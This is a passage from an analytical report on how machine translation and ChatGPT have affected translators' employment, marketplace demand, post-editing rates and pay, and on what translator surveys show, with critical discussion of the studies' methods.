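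The finding may also help explain how the occupation could grow while the software improved. Machine translation can replace both professional translators and bilingual employees who helped out with letters. Counts of translators show only the effect on professionals, but many more bilingual employees may be affected.

### Job advertisements in ten countries

*Not lost in translation*, the OECD's study of job advertisements, is the main source covering several countries. The advertisements are from 2015 to 2019 in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Google switched to neural translation in the middle of this period, and ChatGPT came out three years after it ended.

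Marques (2023) found in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that demand for language professionals stayed roughly constant. Job advertisements fell considerably in Britain between 2016 and 2017 and then stabilised. In the United States and Canada they rose noticeably between 2018 and 2019, and over the whole period they increased in all four continental European countries except Sweden. Marques, who works for Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, calls the stability "very good news for translators".

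The OECD went further in *Bridging language barriers*, concluding that advances in machine translation "did not replace the work of language professionals" in those years. The data on job advertisements don't justify so firm a conclusion. If demand would have grown by 20 percent without the software, a steady number of advertisements would mean that the software replaced a good deal of work. A steady number is also compatible with Llanos-Paredes and Frey's finding that growth was slower where use of machine translation was high. Employers also often advertise to replace someone who has left, so advertisements can continue for years in a shrinking occupation.

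Job advertisements for language professionals changed more in content than in number. In the English-speaking countries, the average advertisement listed 8 skills in 2015 and 12 in 2019. The share listing digital skills rose from 26 to 33 percent. In the European countries, the share listing core AI skills rose from 1.4 to 3.6 percent.

More than 4.5 percent of the English-language advertisements in 2019 asked for editing or post-editing. This share is small, probably because agencies give most post-editing to freelancers they already know, as Fairman says they do with work in general. If so, job advertisements are least representative of post-editing, the part of the market that software changed most.

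### The spread of pay

The median can also stay the same while pay differences between translators grow. If the two worst-paid of five translators lose $10,000 each and the two best-paid gain $10,000 each, the median doesn't change. Pym and Torres-Simón (2021), in *Is automation changing the translation profession?*, found that pay in professional translation services already varied widely for structural reasons, and saw some signs that the spread could increase in parts of the market. Large agencies adopt automated workflows more than small companies and individual freelancers do, so translators who depend on large agencies may do worse than those with their own clients.

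They finished the paper in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and described their evidence on future dispersion as only signs. They also thought a direct link between machine translation and the disappearance of translators was far from obvious, since the industry was still growing. Their concern about dispersion has held up better than that reassurance, because translator employment in the United States has since nearly stopped growing.

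Wages vary widely among American interpreters and translators who work as employees. In May 2025 the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $37,070 and the highest-paid tenth more than $103,660. The median was $74,320 in government and $60,850 in professional and technical services, the sector that includes translation agencies. These differences existed for many reasons before translation software improved, and figures for a single year can't show whether they are growing.

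Data USA also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. In 2024 it was 0.418 for interpreters and translators and 0.474 for all American workers. This fits the expectation that translation would not produce superstars, but it is weak evidence because pay usually varies less within an occupation than across the whole workforce.

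### China

China's totals need even more care than the American ones. About 6.87 million people in China work in translation, according to industry figures that Peng presented at the Beijing book fair and 樊 reported. That is more than 80 times the American household count, though China has only about four times as many people. The Chinese definition must be far broader, and probably includes people who translate as one part of another job.

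Peng's figures, unlike the American statistics, include an estimate of how much work machines do alone. Chinese companies use technology alone for nearly 30 percent of translation tasks and post-editing for about 40 percent. Both shares have presumably risen quickly, yet the number of people in the industry is still growing slightly.

For translators to have kept as many tasks each as before, the total number of tasks must have grown by over 40 percent since machines began to produce finished translations. If it grew less, each translator now has fewer tasks, or the same number with much of the work already done. Their incomes would differ between these cases even though the number of translators would be the same.

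## What freelance platforms show

Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr keep dated records of the jobs that clients post and pay for. Researchers can use these records to compare translators' work in the months before and after a new tool appeared. Official surveys are too small and too slow for this. Such studies consistently find that translators on these sites lost work, first to Google's neural system and then to ChatGPT. Estimates of the loss to ChatGPT range from about 5 percent to almost half, largely because the studies measure different things.

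### Early but partial evidence

A company that employs a translator can buy translation software and still keep her for years, because dismissing staff takes time and money. A client on a freelance marketplace hires someone for a single document and can decide a week later not to post another. New technology may therefore affect freelance marketplaces earlier and more strongly than ordinary employment, according to *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?*, a commentary from the Online Labour Observatory, which tracks online freelance work.

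The same sites have no record of translators who work in-house, for agencies or directly for companies, and these translators make up most of the industry. Members of the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, have described changes in this work. One used to work for six agencies and now works for two, while many others are moving to clients of their own. Marketplace data would not show the first translator's loss, and would count a freelancer who left the site for better clients as someone who had stopped working.

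For most sellers, a freelance marketplace provides a side income at most. On the large platform that Qiao, Rui and Xiong studied, 5,734 active translators earned an average of $112 a month from translation in 2022 and 2023, and had no translation job in 81 percent of the monthly records. A translator whose earnings on the site fell by a third may have lost only a small part of her total income.

### Google's neural system, then ChatGPT

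In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied individual transactions on one large marketplace in 2016 and 2017, when Google switched to neural translation, and in 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. They separated ordinary translation from transcreation, in which the translator creatively rewrites a text for another culture, as in advertising.

Google's system reduced demand for ordinary translation by what the study calls "economically meaningful magnitudes" but had no detectable effect on demand for transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both by substantially more than Google's system had, and the two reductions were closer in size.

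The evidence that Google's new system reduced translators' work is strong because the system covered only some languages, so the others can serve as a comparison group. A summary of a seminar talk, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, which seems to describe an early version of this research, reports a considerable drop in transactions for the languages the system covered. The later working paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, found the drop both in the market as a whole and in the work of individual translators, so the market did not shrink just because some translators left while the rest stayed as busy as before.

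"No detectable effect" on transcreation does not rule out a modest loss, which could easily escape notice in such a small niche. The working paper claimed only that the effect was stronger on analytical texts than on texts with cultural and emotional elements.

The working paper tested ChatGPT only on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and found the same pattern as for Google. Marketplace records later showed that ChatGPT had also reduced transcreation work. A translator who moved into advertising in 2017, after seeing ordinary work shrink, would have benefited from the move for about five years.

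### Translators compared with construction designers

ChatGPT's effects are harder to study than those of Google's system because ChatGPT became available for almost every language on the same day. Researchers therefore need a comparison group from another kind of work, one that ChatGPT could not do. Qiao, Rui and Xiong chose people who design buildings and other construction projects. Their inflection-point model predicts that freelancers gain from early AI and lose from later AI.

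They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers. They dropped inactive accounts, then paired translators with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. The resulting comparison has 2,276 people, so it leaves out most translators on the site. The data cover six months before ChatGPT's release (May to October 2022) and ten months after it (January to October 2023).

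Relative to the construction designers, translators took on 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less. A similar comparison, covering 3,139 people, found that web developers took on 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. Qiao, Rui and Xiong checked these results by allowing each market its own trend over time and by using generalised synthetic control, which compares the translators with a weighted mix of construction designers whose work had followed a similar pattern to theirs before ChatGPT.

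| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Developers' jobs | Developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Matched pairs with separate market trends | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The estimated effects have the same direction every time, but their size varies. With the synthetic control method, the estimated loss in translators' earnings is half as large, and the estimated gain for developers is two-thirds smaller.

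The loss of jobs also grew during 2023, from 7.4 percent in January to 10.4 percent in April and 11.6 percent in October. Qiao, Rui and Xiong suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

### Logarithms and empty months

The earnings figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Qiao, Rui and Xiong used the logarithm of each freelancer's monthly earnings, a common way to estimate percentage changes. But zero has no logarithm, and in most months most translators earned nothing. The researchers kept those months in the data, which is usually done by adding 1 to every figure before taking the logarithm.

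Suppose that 20 of 100 translators earn $300 each in a month and the other 80 earn nothing. A year later, only 16 earn $300, so total earnings have fallen by 20 percent. A researcher who adds 1 to everyone's earnings, takes logarithms and compares the averages also gets a fall of about 20 percent. If she records the same earnings in cents, she gets 34 percent, and if she records them in thousands of dollars, she gets 1 percent. The dollar result is right only by luck, because the weight the method gives to a drop from some earnings to none depends on the unit, even though that drop is 100 percent in any unit.

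Adding 1 also distorts counts of jobs, even though they have only one natural unit. If the 20 translators had one job each and only 16 had one a year later, the method would show a fall of less than 3 percent. The estimated 9.0 percent loss of jobs is therefore probably too small, while the estimated 29.7 percent loss of earnings could be too large or too small.

For each month, Qiao, Rui and Xiong calculated the share of each translator's new jobs that were translation jobs, counting months with no new jobs as zero. ChatGPT reduced this share by 5.7 percentage points, a large drop given that the average for all translators on the site was 16.9 percent.

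### Thirteen kinds of work

Qiao, Rui and Xiong repeated the matched comparison for eleven other kinds of work. They also estimated how much of each change came with the first ChatGPT and how much came after March 2023, when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4.

| Kind of work | Jobs per freelancer, overall | After the first ChatGPT | Further change after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and localisation | −9.0% | −7.1% | −2.5% |
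| Professional and business writing | −7.6% | −4.4% | −4.2% |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −6.9% | −3.6% | −4.3% |
| Information security and compliance | +5.7% | +11.2% | −6.2% |
| Web development | +6.4% | +6.3% | +0.1% |
| Financial planning | +7.7% | +10.5% | −3.1% |
| Game design and development | +9.5% | +7.3% | +2.6% |
| Community management and tagging | +9.6% | +11.6% | −2.3% |
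| Project management | +10.5% | +8.1% | +2.7% |
| Corporate and contract law | +13.0% | +13.4% | −0.5% |
| Data mining and management | +16.5% | +13.2% | +3.7% |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | +21.0% | +14.0% | +7.7% |
| Photography | +23.9% | +14.9% | +9.9% |

Only the three kinds of work that consist mostly of language lost jobs. Photographers gained the most, but a chatbot that produced only text is unlikely to have brought them a quarter more work within a year. More likely, construction designers, the comparison group, had a bad year. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which slowed building in many countries, and a group can seem to grow when it is compared with one that is shrinking.

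If construction designers lost 5 percent of their work for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the web developers' gain in jobs shrinks from 6.4 percent to about 1 percent, and the translators' loss grows from 9 to nearly 14 percent. The finding that translators lost work is therefore more reliable than the finding that developers gained it.

The last column provides a check on the inflection-point model, which rules out a return from losses to gains. None of the thirteen kinds of work made that change. Qiao, Rui and Xiong count four that went from gains to losses: information security, financial planning, community management and law. However, none of those four later losses is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the one for law is almost exactly zero. GPT-4 also arrived only three and a half months after ChatGPT, so clients who were still getting used to ChatGPT could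 have produced the same pattern.

The study also includes a weekly count of all completed jobs in eleven of these markets, which avoids the problem of empty months. Completed jobs fell by 24 percent in professional writing and by 18 percent in language tutoring and interpretation, far more than the per-freelancer figures in the table. Qiao, Rui and Xiong could not make this count for translation because the site had too many translators for them to collect every job. If translation resembled writing, it lost closer to a quarter of its jobs than a tenth. That is only a rough guide, because in marketing the per-freelancer figure was larger than the figure for all jobs.

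### Experienced translators

Qiao, Rui and Xiong divided translators by how many translation jobs they had done before ChatGPT. The more experienced half lost 13.6 percent of their jobs and the less experienced half 4.3 percent. Among web developers, experience made no difference.

The study offers two explanations. ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer wins clients, or experienced translators may have anticipated its effect and begun to leave. The 2026 journal version states that experienced translators "seem more likely to exit the market". But the study measured only jobs, so a translator who gets no offers looks the same in its records as one who has quit.

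The calculation may also explain part of the gap. A translator who goes from four jobs a month to three loses a quarter of her work, as does one who goes from four jobs a year to three. But if Qiao, Rui and Xiong added 1 to each monthly job count before taking logarithms, the first loss counts as 20 percent and the second as less than 6 percent.

Other evidence suggests that arithmetic doesn't fully explain the gap. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in occupations highly affected by AI lost jobs and earnings, and that the effects were larger for top workers. The average losses were small, about 2 percent of jobs and 5 percent of earnings, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, but the study covered a broader set of occupations than translation.

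### Three million job postings

The studies by Qiao, Rui and Xiong and by Hui, Reshef and Zhou follow freelancers, while Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, counted what clients asked for. They used more than three million postings from one large platform, collected between January 2021 and September 2023, and software sorted these into 116 groups by the skills required.

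The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to help judge what the first ChatGPT could do in each group. They classed 12 groups as substitutable, meaning that someone without expertise could use ChatGPT to get a result of similar quality. They classed 59 as complementary, meaning that the work still needed an expert but ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took. The remaining 45, where ChatGPT could help only a little, served as the comparison.

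After ChatGPT came out, postings in the substitutable groups fell by 24 percent relative to the unaffected groups, where postings rose by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues subtracted 17 from 24 to get an outright fall of 7 percent. This is a mistake because the two percentages have different bases. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.76 gives 0.89, an outright fall of 11 percent.

Demand in most writing and translation groups fell between 20 and 50 percent relative to the trend. It fell 23 percent for Western European translation and less for less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which fits with chatbots being better at Western languages. Requests for "About us" pages on company websites fell by 59 percent. A group that combined Spanish localisation and translation showed no significant fall. Teutloff and colleagues attribute this to the nuance such work requires, but that is hard to reconcile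 with the finding by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal that ChatGPT reduced transcreation as well. The Spanish result may be chance, since the estimates for single groups are imprecise and some groups were already on different trends before ChatGPT.

In the substitutable groups, postings for jobs of up to three weeks fell by 25 percent relative to the unaffected groups. The estimated declines for longer jobs range from 6 to 13 percent, and none is clearly different from zero. Teutloff and colleagues describe this as a shift from short gigs to longer projects. But their figures imply that the number of longer projects stayed about level, so it seems that little replaced the lost short jobs.

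Demand for beginners also grew more slowly in fields where AI was supposed to help. Clients posting a job can specify whether they want a novice, an intermediate or a veteran. Novice postings rose by about 14 percent in the complementary groups and by about a third in the unaffected groups. The decline in demand described in the abstract is therefore only relative, a 15 percent fall compared with the unaffected groups. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies gave AI tools to their own junior staff and then had less need for junior freelancers.

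Postings fell, but the total number of applications hardly changed, so each posting in the substitutable groups drew about 22 percent more applicants. Teutloff and colleagues conclude that clients offered the same budgets for fewer jobs, although they estimate that budgets fell by 12 percent, with a margin of error that just includes zero. They have no data on what clients finally paid, and with more people competing for each job, some translators probably accepted less than the advertised budget.

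### Half or a tenth

The largest estimate comes from the Financial Times newsletter, which reports that new translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Its source is the Online Labour Index, a count of new postings that the Oxford Internet Institute developed. According to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*, the index stopped collecting data in September 2024, when it lost access, so the estimate covers at most 22 months after the release.

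The index team's published analysis shows a much smaller drop, with demand for writing and translation together about 10 percent below the average before ChatGPT.

Averaging explains some of the difference. If postings fall steadily from 100 to 50 over two years, their average is 75, so the same decline can be reported as 50 percent or 25 percent. Combining translation with writing explains more, if writing fell less. For example, if translation made up two-fifths of the combined postings and fell by 25 percent on average while writing did not change, the total would fall by 10 percent. But Teutloff and colleagues also found large losses in writing, so the two figures do not fully agree.

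Neither figure has a comparison group. Part of the fall could be due to the end of the pandemic boom in remote work, although postings in the unaffected groups still grew in 2023. The figures also don't independently confirm the findings of Teutloff and colleagues, who obtained their postings through the same index project. Translation postings on these sites probably fell by at least a quarter, and perhaps by close to half, in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

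### Web developers

The evidence that ChatGPT helped freelance web developers is much weaker than the evidence that it hurt translators, even though web developers are the usual example of freelancers who gained. Only Qiao, Rui and Xiong found a clear gain, and some of it may be a result of comparing web developers with construction designers. Demirci and colleagues, as reported in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that postings fell by 21 percent for software and web development and by 30 percent for writing.

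Teutloff and colleagues found no overall change in demand in the complementary groups, which include most programming. Within them, demand for chatbot builders nearly tripled. Work with JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of websites, was among the hardest-hit programming work. The Online Labour Observatory found no clear change in software jobs.

These results are easier to reconcile if the kinds of work developers did were changing. A client who once paid for a simple website could generate one with AI, while another client began paying for a chatbot on an existing site. Studies would then find losses or gains depending on which kind of job they counted more of.

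Later data from Upwork show a similar split. In a November 2026 report for OpenAI and Upwork, Chin and colleagues found that web development's share of all postings on the site fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. Mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points over the same period. Developers as a whole did not lose share, but those who built only websites may have.

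### The OpenAI and Upwork report

Chin and colleagues also asked, more broadly, whether clients stopped hiring freelancers for the things people now do with ChatGPT. For each of 63 categories of work, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023, to see whether people favoured the chatbot or freelancers. They then checked whether the category had gained or lost share on Upwork by late 2025.

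The results fit substitution in 43 of the 63 categories, where either people used ChatGPT heavily and the category lost share, or they used it little and the category gained share. Another 14 categories lost share although people rarely used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share although people used it heavily. Content writing is the clearest case of substitution, since its postings fell more than twice as fast as postings on Upwork overall.

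This result is a little stronger because noise in the starting figures would tend to hide substitution rather than create it. Both measures divide by the category's share in early 2023. If that share happened to be unusually high, the category would seem to rely little on ChatGPT and would then lose share as it returned to normal, which is the opposite of the substitution pattern.

Still, the report is only descriptive, with no comparison group unaffected by AI. Shares must also add up to 100 percent, so a category's share can fall just because another category has grown. The report emphasises a continuing role for freelancers who deliver finished products, which suits the commercial interests of OpenAI and Upwork.

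The published comparison for 2025 to 2026 lists the 15 categories that gained the most share and the 15 that lost the most, and translation is on neither list. If Chin and colleagues included translation, its share of postings fell by no more than 0.09 points, the smallest loss listed. Translators could still have lost a substantial part of their work. Professional and business writing, which had already lost many jobs by 2023, made up only 0.41 percent of postings in early 2026, after a loss of 0.10 points. In a category that small, a loss of 0.09 points would be almost a fifth of the work.

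### Since 2023

After ChatGPT's release, clients on these sites ordered less translation. The studies agree most closely that the decline came mainly from fewer jobs being posted, especially short ones, and less from lower advertised budgets. They also agree that the decline did not fade during the first year. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found a larger loss in October 2023 than in January, and the index figure implies that the fall continued into 2024.

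Figures specific to translation are scarce after September 2024, when the index closed, and the best later evidence covers all kinds of work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. They examined whether clients still cared as much about who did the work.

In one study, researchers predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from the text of the profile, past ratings and the hourly rate, and measured how much the prediction depended on each. After ChatGPT's release, skills, experience and reputation became less useful for predicting who got hired in the categories most exposed to AI. Their importance fell by about 7.8 percent relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1 percent. Clients in exposed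 categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers. These changes grew until the end of the period, more than three years after the release.

If translation followed this pattern, it would help explain why experienced translators lost more jobs. A long record of satisfied clients is worth less when clients think anyone with ChatGPT can deliver an acceptable text. Translators are probably among the exposed, given their top score in *Working with AI*.

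Siddiq and Zhang's figures may understate the change. They collected the profiles in March 2026, so they missed everyone who had already closed an account. Freelancers whose skills clients had stopped paying for were probably among the most likely to leave. The hourly rates also date from 2026, so the researchers could not see whether a translator had cut her rate since 2022.

Clients have also been leaving some of the sites. According to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, the number of active buyers on Fiverr fell from 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.6 million at the end of 2024 and 3.1 million in December 2025. This 28 percent drop covers all kinds of work, and some of those buyers may have gone to rival sites. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending, finds firms substituting AI for labour but does not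 show what happened to total demand for labour.

None of these sources shows translation work recovering on the marketplaces. The agencies that employ most freelance translators have kept many of them on to correct machine drafts, work that marketplace records barely cover.

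## Post-editing: speed, pay and what translators report

In post-editing, the agency usually runs the translation software. Suppose a broadcaster wants Czech subtitles for an English series. The agency puts the dialogue through the software and sends the result to a freelancer. She compares each English line with the Czech line beside it and corrects the Czech if the meaning differs. The agency pays her less per minute of video, or per word of a document, and expects her to make up the difference by working faster.

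Post-editing doesn't speed up all of a translator's work. In *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators, seven of whom described reading a whole text before starting, to get to know its terms and tone. Checking a draft also adds work. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means studying both texts at once, which he finds two or three times harder than translating. The machine translation expert Antoni Oliver points out in *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* (2026), an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, that modern software writes so fluently that its mistakes are less noticeable.

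### How much time AI saves

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, timed 300 professional translators recruited on the marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr. They worked from English, 100 each into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, to measure their normal speed, and then five more. The texts were about 75 to 115 words long and included summaries of economics research, a question to a British minister and a passage of fiction. Merali randomly gave most of the translators one of 13 large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, while a control group worked without one.

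Translators without AI took an average of 600.7 seconds per text, and those with AI took 413.8, which is 31.1 percent less time, or 1.45 times the speed. The faster work did not come at the expense of quality. Three experienced professionals graded the translations on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it. Merali calls this difference not statistically significant, but another estimate in the same paper, which allows for differences between languages and texts, is a gain of 0.24 points, with a margin of error that excludes zero.

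The size of the saving is less certain. Translators did 1,392 of the 1,500 timed translations with AI and 108 without it, so the control group had about 22 people. The paper's figures give a margin of error of about 1.2 to 1.7 times the unaided speed. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats five translations by one person as if five people had done them.

Post-editors may also save less time than Merali's participants, who could use the AI as they liked and didn't have to start from an agency's draft. The participants' average grade was far below the 6 points that earned a bonus, and a translator who must catch every error in a contract would need more time than they did.

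A model trained with ten times as much computing power cut the time by a further 12.3 percent and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Slower translators gained most of the extra speed. Merali split the participants into halves by how long they took on the first, unaided text. A tenfold larger model cut the time by 21.1 percent in the slower half and by 4.9 percent in the faster half, and the smaller figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures measure the benefit of a better model, not the total benefit of having AI. The difference still matters for pay because agencies usually pay fast and slow translators the same post-editing rate.

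If checking takes up most of the time, software might help by marking the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested this by timing translators as they corrected machine drafts from English into Italian and Dutch. The highlights made the Italian group faster but hardly affected the Dutch group. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators given highlights were slower with them than without, taking up to twice as long. A post-editor who can't trust the highlights has to check them as well as the text.

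### The break-even speed

A freelancer's hourly income is her rate multiplied by the amount of work she completes in an hour. If the rate falls by a fraction *d*, she has to work 1/(1 − *d*) times as fast to earn the same per hour.

Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To earn the same per hour, a subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts in Spanish, English and Estonian, said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. She would have to work about twice as fast to earn the same per hour.

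| Rate cut | Speed needed to break even | Change in hourly income at 1.45 times the old speed | Change at 1.7 times the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 percent | 1.45 | None | +17 percent |
| 40 percent (Lee) | 1.67 | −13 percent | +2 percent |
| 50 percent (legal, financial and academic texts) | 2.0 | −27 percent | −15 percent |
| 70 percent (subtitles) | 3.3 | −56 percent | −49 percent |

The 40 percent row is based on the client discount that Lee reported, on the assumption that agencies cut translators' rates by the same proportion. The 31 percent is the average share of time that AI saved in Merali's trial. A larger rate cut lowers a translator's hourly income unless the translator saves more time than that average.

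If a subtitler used to finish six minutes of video an hour and earned $30, he must finish 20 minutes an hour at the new rate to earn the same. He then has three minutes to work on each minute of video, including the minute it takes to watch it.

Two translators reported the rate cuts to a journalist writing a book about people most exposed to technological change, so other agencies may have cut rates less. Merali's trial also didn't include subtitles, and some translators may speed up more on them. But these uncertainties are unlikely to close the gap between 1.45 and 3.3.

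Better software may narrow the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a follow-up in other professions, Merali found that each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 percent. At that pace, translators would reach twice their unaided speed almost four years after the trial, and 3.3 times after ten. They would gain only if agencies did not cut rates again in the meantime.

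Even a translator who breaks even per hour will earn less in a year unless clients send her enough extra text.

### Who keeps the saving

Almost none of the saving goes to paying for the AI. In Merali's trial, it cost less than a dollar in total for nearly 1,400 translations. The participants kept the benefit, because they earned a fixed sum plus bonuses for quality, on the same terms whether or not they had AI.

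Who benefits from the time saved depends partly on whether the client or the translator runs the software. The best figures come from ELIS Research's annual *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, in which 654 independent translators and interpreters took part. Clients had already machine-translated 24 percent of their projects before sending them out, the same share as a year earlier. But the proportion of independents who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58 to 69 percent, and the proportion who did so in at least half of their projects rose from 16 to 29 percent. A translator who runs the software herself and still charges her full rate keeps the whole benefit of working faster, so at 1.45 times her old speed she earns 45 percent more per hour.

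Translators who gain from working faster with AI may not keep that gain for long. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators, almost all of them Chinese, in the spring of 2025. One told a client about using AI, at the client's request, and was paid less for the work. Part-time translators had clients who wanted lower prices because they assumed AI made the work faster. Once clients assume this of everyone, even translators who don't use AI may have to accept lower prices.

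Clients also seem to have received much of the saving when agencies cut translators' rates. The language companies in the ELIS survey, most of them small, reported falling prices but a stable gross margin of 38 percent on translation. If an agency pays its translators less and keeps the same margin, it must be charging its clients less. Large agencies may behave differently, and the survey under-represents them. Most independents said it was virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms or general conditions with large agencies.

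Lower prices could still help translators if clients bought much more human translation as a result. In TNW's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024), Marco Trombetti, who heads the translation company Translated, claimed that this was happening and said that all his customers who used machine translation on a large scale were also spending more on human translation. He gave no figures, and a company expanding abroad would probably buy more of both anyway.

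Some results of the ELIS survey support him. Post-editing rose by 7 percentage points to 27 percent of language companies' revenue, but ordinary human translation also rose, by 5 points to 37 percent. Half of the companies reported that their total revenue had fallen, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent reported growth, averaging 16 percent. These figures imply an average fall of about 7 percent, but since ordinary translation's share grew, its revenue would have risen by about 8 percent. However, the companies that responded in 2025 were smaller than those in 2024, which may be the only reason the shares changed.

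### What translators say they have lost

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 responses. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36 percent of the translators who responded said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Thirty-seven percent of the translators had used generative AI themselves.

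The 787 respondents included novelists, poets, journalists and illustrators as well as translators, so the number of translators was much smaller. Chechelnitsky and colleagues mistakenly describe all 787 as members of a translators' organisation. If 100 of the respondents were translators, the margin of error on the 36 percent would be about 9 percentage points either way, even in a random sample.

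In the 2025 ELIS survey, 57 percent of independents said they earned enough from freelance work, and 23 percent were considering giving up freelancing. Fewer than half thought freelancing was a viable long-term option. ELIS Research warns that its data are not objective and verifiable, and reflect the market's mood as well as reality.

Prices began to fall in 2023, but in the 2024 ELIS survey the share of independents who expected their own activity to grow was 12 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to shrink. By the 2025 edition, more independents reported a fall in revenue than a rise, and they expected little growth in the year ahead. According to the passages in CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition still reports "widespread concerns", but also describes many in the industry as adding AI to their work, offering new services or moving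 into specialised sectors.

Fewer surveys cover translators outside Europe. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in November and December 2025. Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI-based tools, 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving, 52.8 percent were not and 17.8 percent were undecided. Of the 307 who answered a question about the use of AI in the profession, 44 percent had mixed feelings, over a quarter felt positive and slightly fewer felt negative.

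| Survey | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French translators' society, in Bowker and Rodrigues | 2022 | Considering a change of career | 9 percent |
| ELIS Research | 2025 edition | Considering ending freelance activity | 23 percent |
| UK quality-of-life survey, in Bowker and Rodrigues | Published 2025 | Will stay in the profession for at least five years | 66 percent agreed |
| Bowker and Rodrigues | November to December 2025 | Thinking of leaving because of AI tools | 29.4 percent |

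The 9 and 29.4 percent figures come from different countries and different questions, so the gap between them does not measure a change over time. A freelancer who takes a salaried translation job would count in the ELIS figure but not in the Quebec one. Quebec's translators had another reason to worry, because the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, had announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

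Respondents to the UK survey were more positive about the work itself. Four universities surveyed 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, and ITI (2026) reports that overall satisfaction was moderately high. But ITI had reported two months earlier that only a quarter of respondents felt their pay was fair for their experience. In written comments, 30 said they were considering leaving, most often because they had too little work or their rates were too low.

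In 2024, the Belgian translators' association CBTI-BKVT (2025) asked freelancers about their rates and how satisfied they were with their income from each of translation, revision and post-editing. A single question about income can hide differences between these services, since a translator may be content with what she earns from her own clients but unhappy with what an agency pays her for post-editing.

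According to Bowker and Rodrigues, Girletti and Lefer found that job satisfaction among freelancers in Belgium, Switzerland and France depended on many factors. Some found post-editing less stimulating than translating. In France, some remained moderately optimistic about their careers, while others objected to post-editing, especially when agencies imposed it at lower rates.

### Who answers surveys

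Answering these surveys is voluntary, and translators who have lost work have more reason to respond. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that freelancers may be especially motivated because AI threatens them more. In Quebec, 175 people completed the survey, about 6 percent of the association's members. The 29.4 percent who were thinking of leaving amount to 58 people. If none of the members who didn't answer the question were thinking of leaving, the true share in the association would be only 2 percent. That is unlikely, but the survey can't show where the true share falls between 2 and 29 percent, or whether it is higher.

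Other biases lead to losses being understated. Surveys miss translators who have already left the profession, and they include few newcomers. In Quebec, 79 percent of respondents had more than ten years of experience. In the ELIS survey, the least experienced group made up only 3 percent of the independents. That group's confidence that freelancing was sustainable had fallen to 41 percent, but the figure is based on about 20 people.

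Most surveys also reach translators through professional associations, whose members may have better clients than other translators. In the 2025 ELIS, 70 percent of independents belonged to an association. The 2026 edition was open to anyone in the industry, according to the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025). An open survey gets more answers than a random sample would, but nobody can calculate how well those answers represent the industry.

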